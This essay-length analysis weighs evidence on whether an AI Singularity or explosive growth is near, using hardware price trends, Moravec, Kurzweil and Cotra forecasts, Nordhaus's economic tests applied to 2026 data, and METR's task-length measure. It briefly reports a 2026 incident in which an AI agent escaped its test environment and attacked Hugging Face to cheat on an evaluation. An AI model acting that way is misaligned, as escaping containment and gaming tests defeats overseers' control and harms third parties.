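1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

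The result also depends on when we start counting, since counting from the first mammals gives a very different answer from counting from the Industrial Revolution. In his later paper, MacAskill called Ord's proposal a "red herring". He thinks that if early people have more influence, we should learn this from evidence about their situation instead of assuming it at the start.

Ord answered that he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones, not for strength in a population of known size. He thought MacAskill's approach proved too much, because anyone using it would conclude, before looking at the dangers, that extinction or a lock-in of values in the next century was almost impossible.

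Ord's approach suits questions about when something first happens, such as when superhuman AI will arrive. MacAskill's suits the question of whether we have more influence than everyone who comes later. His tiny probabilities are therefore a good reason to doubt that our choices will decide the whole future, but a weak reason to doubt that superhuman AI will come soon, because it could do so without anyone now alive being able to steer the result.

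MacAskill considers fast growth the best argument against his own view. If critical inventions decide the future, a period of rapid invention is more likely to contain them. But Karnofsky's limits allow such a period to last for thousands of years, so they don't single out this century. In 2019 MacAskill put the chance that we live at the most influential time between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called the range "very made-up".

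### Claims that the takeoff has begun

Some people in the AI industry say that the decisive change is already under way. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". His main evidence was that AI had begun to help people build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected robots to build more robots, and profits from AI to pay for more data centres. He thought daily life would still feel fairly normal, because people quickly get used to each new advance.

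He predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights, and it did. By September, according to Klainerman, up to 10,000 of OpenAI's agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Altman's picture of the takeoff is less convincing. He describes progress as an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is really "one smooth curve". Kelly's objection applies to any exponential. The curve looks the same from every point, so a takeoff can't have started in 2025 any more than in 1925. The feedback loops Altman describes could make growth faster than exponential, which would answer the objection but contradict his description of the curve.

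Altman's dates for the Singularity have also been inconsistent. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". By December, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he was saying that it was about to begin and asking AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. He had earlier said that we were past the event horizon, and he would not have moved forward and then back in this way if he were tracking a measured quantity.

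People disputed the claim from the start. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported a heated debate on social media but thought new research supported Altman. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the Singularity, because the agent was still pursuing a task people had set, could not sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down.

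Klainerman sets a similar standard. AI systems have improved parts of the process that produces them, but he wants to see that process keep improving itself with no outside input except computing power, electricity and data. He compares this to attempts to create life from simple chemicals, where researchers can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. His test is reasonable for a finished intelligence explosion but too strict for the start of one. The Industrial Revolution was already under way when factories still relied on people to build, run and improve them.

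Others have since agreed with Altman. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), thinks that the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". As a test, Aaronson asks whether the news of September 2026, sent back twenty years, would have looked like the beginning of an AI Singularity, and he says it would. This test stops people from raising their standards each time AI meets them, but it measures how surprised people would have been, and a revolution in mathematics could surprise them while leaving most of the economy unchanged.

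Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. AI could be heading towards automated research, superhuman ability and a transformed economy without reaching all three within a few years. Altman, Clark and Aaronson give much better evidence about direction than about speed.

### Evidence available from inside a transition

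People living through a transition can easily miss it. In 1798, Malthus published his theory that population would always grow to the limit of the food supply, when English productivity had probably been rising for about two centuries. People can also announce a transition that never happens, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as one.

World economic growth is the simplest measure of whether a transition has begun. Karnofsky notes that it has generally stayed between slightly below zero and about 7 per cent a year, so several years in a row above 7 per cent would be a clear departure, unless the economy was only recovering from a slump. But growth would be a late sign if AI first transformed a few small industries.

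In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin suggests an early test, which is whether information technology's share of the economy is growing. People buy more computation when it gets cheaper. If halving the price doubles the amount they buy, total spending stays the same, and for decades demand has been close enough to this to keep the share roughly constant. If demand rises faster than the price falls, the share grows, and very capable AI could eventually take over most of the economy. Otherwise AI may transform programming and mathematics but leave much else as it was. In November 2026 Quiggin found the more limited outcome slightly more plausible, but thought that nobody could be sure. The test should count what customers pay for AI, not what companies spend on data centres, because companies can build them for demand that never appears.

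The feedback loop is under way if each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next. Fast progress is not enough evidence of this, because companies can also get it by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Researchers would have to find that AI progress is speeding up by more than the extra people and money can explain.

Under stagnation, growth in the richest countries would keep drifting down, and each further advance would take more researchers than the last. If AI systems came to do most of the world's research and growth still stayed near 2 per cent for decades, that would be strong evidence against an economic explosion, although a few decades would be too short to test Karnofsky's claim that such growth can't last another 8,200 years.

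## Forecasts of human-level machines from computer hardware

Growth statistics would show a transition only after it had begun. People trying to predict when superhuman AI will arrive have mostly extrapolated the falling price of computation, the trend that Vinge defended against Chislenko in 1998. Engineers can measure this trend directly, and there is a plausible reason for it to matter to machine intelligence.

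### The price of computation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices. His unit of speed was that of a person adding two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds. Because a mechanical adding machine and a laptop do different jobs, he had to link different tests, from simple addition to suites of modern programs. As a check, a colleague timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and the result was within about 15 per cent of the index. By 2006 a calculation cost about seven trillion times less than it had by hand in 1850.

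The table converts his growth rates into doubling times for the computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The last row comes from *Chip performance per dollar*, an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1850 to the early 1940s | about 23 years |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
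| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |
| 2023–2025 (AI chips) | 1.7 years |

The rate rose in two jumps, around 1945 and 1985, with a slowdown between them that Nordhaus could not explain. It has since fallen back to roughly its level in the 1950s and 1960s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the latest slowdown began in the mid-2010s, even after allowing for new kinds of chip and cloud computing.

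Three years is a short period, and Epoch AI's series was nearly flat until mid-2024, after which a new generation of Nvidia chips roughly doubled it. But longer series give similar results. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues find that the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years since the mid-2000s while their price has doubled every five years, so speed per dollar has doubled about every two years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) also finds a doubling time of about two years for 16-bit arithmetic, but only 16 months if each chip uses the shortest numbers it can handle. Designers can't keep shortening the numbers for long, since a number needs at least one bit.

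Earlier writers saw a smoother acceleration. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) thought that calculators were a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940. He thought the doubling time had then shrunk from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and might shrink further. Kurzweil similarly put it at three years in the period before 1950 and one year by 2000. In Nordhaus's data, however, the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and costs fell about as slowly as in the rest of the economy. The pre-war figures are poor, but Nordhaus says that estimates differ by up to a factor of three, which is too little to explain the difference from Moravec's figure.

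*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* argues that every relevant measure has improved superexponentially over a long enough span, but could not determine whether the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. The recent slowdown makes such a date less likely. Computing gives good support to Kurzweil's idea that new methods replace exhausted ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but the doubling times he described have stopped shrinking.

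### From a brain to a date

To turn this trend into a forecast, we need to know how many operations per second a brain performs, how many a given sum of money buys today, and how quickly that number doubles. Then

date = today + doubling time × log₂(brain's speed / speed the money buys today)

Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

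He found support for this in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power when playing chess, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec's estimate also kept rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the 1970s with 10¹², from a count of the brain's switching operations. In the 1980s he got 10¹³ by scaling up the retina by number of neurons, and 10¹⁴ by scaling it by volume instead. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near*.

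In 1990, $1,000 bought about a million instructions per second. Starting from there, the formula gives these dates for a $1,000 computer as fast as a brain.

| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2040 | 2056 |

A brain estimate that is a hundred times too low makes the forecast only 7 to 13 years too early, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. The forecast is much more sensitive to errors about the pace of doubling. Doubling every two years instead of every year delays the date in the middle row by 27 years. Someone willing to spend $1 million on the machine would get it ten doublings, or 10 to 20 years, sooner.

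### What the money bought

Moravec expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second. This is very close to Moravec's target and implies a doubling every 16 months since 1990.

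The comparison is rough. An operation on an AI chip is not the same as an instruction in 1998, the figure is the chip's theoretical maximum, and it leaves out the rest of the computer. It also relies on a thirtieth of a data-centre chip, which nobody sells for home use. But even a tenfold error would shift the date by less than six years at the current pace. Memory has lagged further behind. Moravec thought a brain held about 100 million megabytes, and $1,000 buys far less fast memory than that. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory attached to Nvidia's chips has doubled only about every 3.3 years.

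Kurzweil's hardware forecast was less accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2025, but it bought roughly a hundredth of that. At the current pace, $1,000 would buy the amount he predicted in about 2037.

### The forecasts against events

The date usually associated with Moravec, the 2020s, is when he thought computers would be powerful enough for human-level machines. He expected the machines themselves to come later. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water in 1998, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skills were on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century.

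Moravec's earlier forecast had been much too optimistic. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain, argued that the gap could be closed in ten years, and thought human equivalence possible by the next decade. The forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded.

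In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) compared several estimates of the brain's power with the hardware trend and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. The table lists these forecasts with the others. The last one, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, is explained below.

| Forecast | Hardware | Ability | Position in December 2026 |
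|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Argument did not depend on a trend | Ultraintelligent machine probably before 2001 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1978 | Gap could close in ten years | Human equivalence perhaps by the next decade | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Progress continues | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations in a home computer before 2030 | All human abilities by about 2050 | Hardware nearly right, ability open |
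| Bostrom, 1998 | Reaches brain level early in the century | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ operations for $1,000 by about 2025 | Human level by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Hardware late, ability open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Computation for training keeps growing | Human-level AI in about 2053 (median) | Open, but she now expects it sooner |

The dates forecast by Vinge and Kurzweil will be the first to pass. Vinge's forecast spans 25 years, so it would be a less precise success than Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Kurzweil could also be right about when machines reach human-level ability despite having been wrong about hardware by a factor of a hundred, which would suggest that the estimate of the brain's computing power had not mattered much.

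### Cotra's report and the missing factor of three

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how much computation it takes to run a mind. Modern AI systems first have to be trained, which takes far more. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ operations. A machine performing Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would have needed about 32 years. Moravec predicted that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the result. But he based the date of his forecast on the price of the robot's computer.

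Cotra instead based her forecast on the computation needed for training. According to *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She made several guesses about how much computation its training would need, each anchored to something in biology, and took a weighted average. One anchor was the computation done by a human brain. Another was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of it by nematode worms. She then estimated how fast "effective" computation would grow, counting both bigger training runs and better algorithms that get more out of each operation. Her median date was about 2053.

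In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Scott Alexander used an analysis by John Crox to compare Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. She had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her assumptions about spending and chip prices were about right. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent or so she expected.

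The assumed growth rate can change a forecast by a decade. If human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective computation than was available in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold annual growth.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers could not yet work on that goal directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become easy.

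With the newer figures, Davidson's later version of her model puts human-level AI in 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because it matches what many people in the field now expect. But agreement between two forecasts doesn't show that either is right, and human-level AI could still arrive much later.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the forecast was wrong, and that averaging over anchors as strange as the worms hid how little anyone knew about the right answer. It also argues that AI sped up partly because companies found a new way to use computation, letting trained systems work longer on each question, which Cotra's model did not include. The complaint about averaging is fair, but the mistake about algorithms contributed far more to the error. Alexander reports that using only the most plausible anchor, the human brain working on tasks of hours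 to days, hardly changes the result.

Cotra's own forecasts have moved in the same direction. In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040. In March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the predictions about software engineering she had made in January for the rest of that year were much too conservative. Unlike Kelly's travelling mirage, which keeps receding, her forecast date comes closer with each revision, but it is no more stable.

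### Very fast insects

In the 1998 debate, Chislenko objected that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He argued that if we can imitate a small insect today, a millionfold increase in speed and memory will give us only many very fast insects. The philosopher Max More similarly argued that running a human-level machine faster would not make it much cleverer, and that it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

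Moravec's answer was that AI researchers had hardly tried using more powerful hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept working with about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as computing power became cheaper. When they got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. He also noticed that the best programs on slow computers were written by hand, while those on faster computers learned from examples.

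Chislenko's insects could not learn. A program that learns can use extra computation to acquire new abilities instead of repeating the old ones faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training with more computation, power and data has consistently led to better performance. This is strong evidence against the claim that more hardware gives only speed, at least for the systems people have built so far.

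But Chislenko also said that further progress would need better methods of design, and he was largely right about that. In Alexander's figures, computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so better design contributed nearly half of the progress. The price of a given level of ability has therefore fallen much faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that reaching a given score on AI tests gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, through better hardware, better algorithms and competition between companies. Better chips alone give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year.

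### How much credit the forecasters deserve

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast is one of the most successful trend forecasts in this subject. He named a speed, a price and a deadline, and the result was close nearly thirty years later. Engineers had predicted in the mid-1970s and again in 1996 that chip progress was about to end, but it continued both times. Moravec's reasoning was partly wrong, since he expected the pace to increase and new quantum devices to replace ordinary transistors.

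The forecasts of ability deserve less credit, even if one of the dates still in the future turns out to be correct. If ten people each pick a different decade of this century for superhuman AI and it arrives before 2100, one of them must be right, and people will remember that one. People remember Moravec for the 2020s and hardly ever for 1978. To judge the method fairly, we would need a complete list of the dates people derived from hardware, including those they later dropped. Still, hardware trends led Moravec to expect rapid progress within decades when, by his account, many experienced AI researchers thought a few centuries more believable.

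He wrongly thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what a person could do, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. Companies now spend far more than that on training. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in computation, measured in doublings, and most of the rest comes from larger budgets. Budgets can't keep growing this fast for long. At 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Anyone who extends the recent growth in training computation past that point needs a reason to expect either much cheaper computation or far better algorithms.

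## Economic statistics as a test for an approaching Singularity

Companies can keep enlarging their training budgets only if AI eventually pays for them by raising economic output. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021), who had documented the collapse in the price of computation, looked for signs of this in official statistics. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which advances in information technology and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. This definition does not require superhuman machines. Nordhaus worked out how the statistics should look if explosive growth were approaching, and concluded that it was not near.

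### Why substitution decides the matter

Cheap computing could cause explosive growth in two ways. On the demand side, people could spend a growing share of their money on information goods, which improve very quickly, until those goods dominate the economy. On the supply side, machines and software could replace workers in producing everything else. Both depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between things when relative prices change.

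Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to everything else. If people respond by using 2 per cent more of it relative to everything else, the elasticity is 2. If they use half a per cent more, it is 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, so computing's share of spending stays the same.

In a simple example, an economy spends 5 per cent of its money on information goods and the rest on other goods and services. Productivity rises by 20 per cent a year in the information sector and by 1 per cent elsewhere, so the relative price of information goods halves about every four years. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by spending.

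| Years from the start | Elasticity 0.5: information's share, growth | Elasticity 1: information's share, growth | Elasticity 1.5: information's share, growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5%, 1.95% | 5%, 1.95% | 5%, 1.95% |
| 20 | 0.9%, 1.2% | 5%, 1.95% | 23%, 5.4% |
| 40 | 0.2%, 1.03% | 5%, 1.95% | 63%, 12.9% |
| 60 | 0.03%, 1.01% | 5%, 1.95% | 91%, 18.2% |

If the elasticity is below 1, people soon have nearly all the computing they want and spend the savings on haircuts, housing and nursing care. Almost all spending then goes to the slow sector, and the economy grows only as fast as that sector does, however fast computers improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Quiggin proposes watching information technology's share of the economy, which would test this demand route.

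Growth in the example can't exceed 20 per cent a year, even with an elasticity of 1.5, so output never becomes infinite. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticizes Nordhaus for not distinguishing explosions that reach infinity at a finite date from those that never do.

The supply route works through production. Let K be capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, and let L be labour. If the two start out equally important, a standard formula for output is

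Y = [½K^r + ½L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity (other than 1). Start with one unit of each and hold labour fixed. If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as much capital raises output by a factor of 1.98, and no amount of capital can raise it by more than 2, because the workers have become the bottleneck. If σ is 2, the same increase in capital raises output thirtyfold, and another hundredfold increase raises it a further 84 times. Capital can then do without labour. Output grows roughly in proportion to capital, and people can invest part of it in still more capital. If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

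Nordhaus's typical simulation, which Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, has a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth in the simulation accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant.

Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) puts it at 0.41 to 0.75, which would rule out the supply route. But *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one* (Chilarescu, 2021) cites a cross-country comparison that generally found values above 1 in richer countries. All these estimates come from a time when machines could not do most jobs, so they are a poor guide to how easily AI could replace workers such as accountants.

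Past automation shows how long a bottleneck can last. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) treats AI as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises capital's share of income. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the automated tasks become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on them. The two effects can cancel out, which would explain why growth and capital's share stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century while machines took over more and more jobs.

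### Nordhaus's six diagnostics

Nordhaus drew six predictions from the supply route and compared them with mostly American data. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of his paper, summarises the results.

| Measure | What a Singularity would predict | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | Passed |
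| Price of capital goods | Falls fast | Falling slowly, except for computers | Failed |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises | Slowly falling | Failed |
| Information's share of the capital stock | Becomes dominant | Rising slowly | Passed |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing | Failed |

Wages should rise on this route even though workers receive a shrinking share of income, because total income grows faster than their share falls. In the example with an elasticity of 2, labour's share falls from 50 to 9 per cent while output rises thirtyfold, so wages rise more than fivefold.

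At the rates Nordhaus found, capital's share would take roughly a century to approach 100 per cent, and information would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Those estimates extend the trends in straight lines, which can overstate the time needed when a share starts small. In the table of the two-sector economy with an elasticity of 1.5, information's share rises from 5 to 6.9 per cent in the first four years. At that rate it would take about another 90 years to reach half, but it gets there 34 years after the start. Capital's share is already near half, where an S-curve is steepest, so a straight line is less likely to overstate the time it needs to approach 100 per cent.

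The test of capital per unit of output, one of the four that failed, may also be unfair. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates Nordhaus's tests, dropped this measure because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. If improving machines did all the work, each unit of capital would produce ever more output, and the ratio would fall, as it did in Nordhaus's data. The failures on productivity and wages are stronger evidence against an approaching Singularity, because almost any account of explosive growth requires productivity to rise faster.

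Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether these results should outweigh Roodman's curve. One thought that Nordhaus relied on little data from a short period and on stronger assumptions about how technology works. They also expected the recent stagnation to persist and delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years, because periods of slow growth tend to last and Roodman's model ignores this. Both points seem right. Nordhaus's tests are better evidence about the next decade or two than about the rest of the century.

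### The same tests in 2026

Official figures now cover several years of widespread AI use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports American productivity, pay and labour's share of income. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, covers equipment prices, and the Stanford lab tracks the make-up of the capital stock.

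| Measure | Latest figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Faster than in the 2010s, but near the average since 1947 |
| Capital's share of income | Labour's share down to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Passes |
| Price of capital goods | Memory chips and other inputs to data centres have become dearer | Fails |
| Information's share of capital | Computing equipment's share of all equipment back to its level of the early 2000s; software and research still gaining | Passes weakly |
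| Wage growth | Real hourly pay up 0.7% over the year | Fails |
| World growth (not one of Nordhaus's six) | 3.1% expected for 2026 | Fails |

Productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the twelve years before. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so growth has only returned to about its long-run average.

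The fall in labour's share is the most striking result. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at 66.2 per cent in late 1960. However, in a speech reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the decline from 2001, when the share was still somewhere between 60 and 65 per cent. AI can't have started the decline, and since 2001 the share has fallen by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would take another 100 to 180 years to reach zero, so Nordhaus would get much the same answer today as before.

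The Stanford lab tracks twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity. In July 2026 it found strong evidence of a transformation in two of them, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence". It compares each indicator with the range that would be likely if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level. A result in the top fifth of that range counts as at least mild evidence, so about two or three of the twelve would qualify even if nothing had changed. Six qualified, which is suggestive, though several of the indicators are correlated.

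The two strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years before modern AI. Because the lab holds the trend flat after 2010, a continuation of that earlier rise counts as evidence. This method is reasonable for detecting a slow transformation, but it can't show that AI has changed the pace.

Growth figures also provide a check on Kurzweil's own forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* calculates that, if he had been right, the American economy would have grown by at least 3.5 per cent a year from about 2002. Up to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

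### An investment boom is not yet a productivity boom

AI is already easy to see in the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025.

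A data centre adds to output in the year it is built, even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. It makes the rest of the economy more productive only if its customers produce more per hour of work. Wachter and Wachter therefore treat spending on data centres as a sign of what companies expect. They calculate that the spending makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7, and warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match.

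Economists disagree about whether the wider gains have begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks they have. In his view, productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investments. The same article quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who inferred a large contribution from AI because output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, initially saw no effect in national figures but changed position in March 2026 after a big upward revision.

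Carollo and colleagues think AI's effect on national productivity is still small, because most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon also dates the gains to before AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output growth rose to about 5 per cent a year in the late-1990s boom, whereas recent productivity growth looks more like that of 2009, when companies cut labour faster than output fell.

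The sceptics have the better case on the national figures. Over the past year American output rose by only 2.6 per cent, and productivity rose almost as much because people worked hardly any more hours. Either automation or cautious hiring could produce that pattern. Even Brynjolfsson's lab classed productivity growth as neutral in July. Brown's evidence is more persuasive for the technology sector, where we would expect the first gains.

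Economists disagree more about the future. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains", with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that the tasks AI was meant to perform could hardly add up to very large gains for the whole economy. AI has since become far more capable, which weakens an estimate based on the tasks of 2024, but the tasks AI still can't do remain a bottleneck.

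### How late the statistics would notice

In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, readers objected that present economic data would not reveal a self-accelerating break. The two-sector example supports this objection. All three economies start with the same growth rate and the same information share, although one is heading for 20 per cent growth and another for 1 per cent. Four years later, these two are growing at 2.3 and 1.7 per cent, a difference that an ordinary business cycle could hide. The gap in information's share of spending, 6.9 per cent against 3.6 per cent, is much easier to notice. Shares of spending and income can therefore give an earlier warning than growth rates.

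Statisticians might also miss gains that have already happened. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises one reason, the "J-curve" described by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. Companies first spend heavily on reorganising themselves, statisticians don't count much of that spending as investment, and measured productivity rises only later. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely appear in the statistics (Khanna, 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). That is plausible for better medical advice or free software, but less so for a Singularity, because an economy that doubled every few years would need far more factories and electricity, which statisticians do count.

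Financial markets might react sooner, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which pushes interest rates up. Between June and July 2026, the Stanford lab reclassified real interest rates from neutral to mild evidence. But government borrowing also affects interest rates. The Federal Reserve (2026) also notes that markets have responded strongly to news about AI, while output and employment show few signs of a broad transformation.

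Nordhaus's tests therefore have some power, but only over a short horizon. The statistics for 2026 are good evidence against the claim that explosive growth has already spread through the economy, but they are little evidence against its beginning in 2035, because they could look the same even if it were going to.

The next few years should be more informative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, about ten times as fast as it has fallen since 2001. Changes that large would be obvious in official statistics. In the paper's modest case, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, which would be very hard to see because official estimates are uncertain. The Bureau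 of Labor Statistics, for example, revised its estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent.

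## Measured trends in what AI can do

AI's effects appear in official statistics only after companies use it. Researchers can learn about its abilities sooner by giving AI systems tasks and counting how many they complete. Turning these counts into a long trend is harder, because a test that every system fails one year may be easy for all systems a few years later.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes half the time.

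METR first hires people to do the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people average about five years' experience and get the same instructions as the AI. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

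An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

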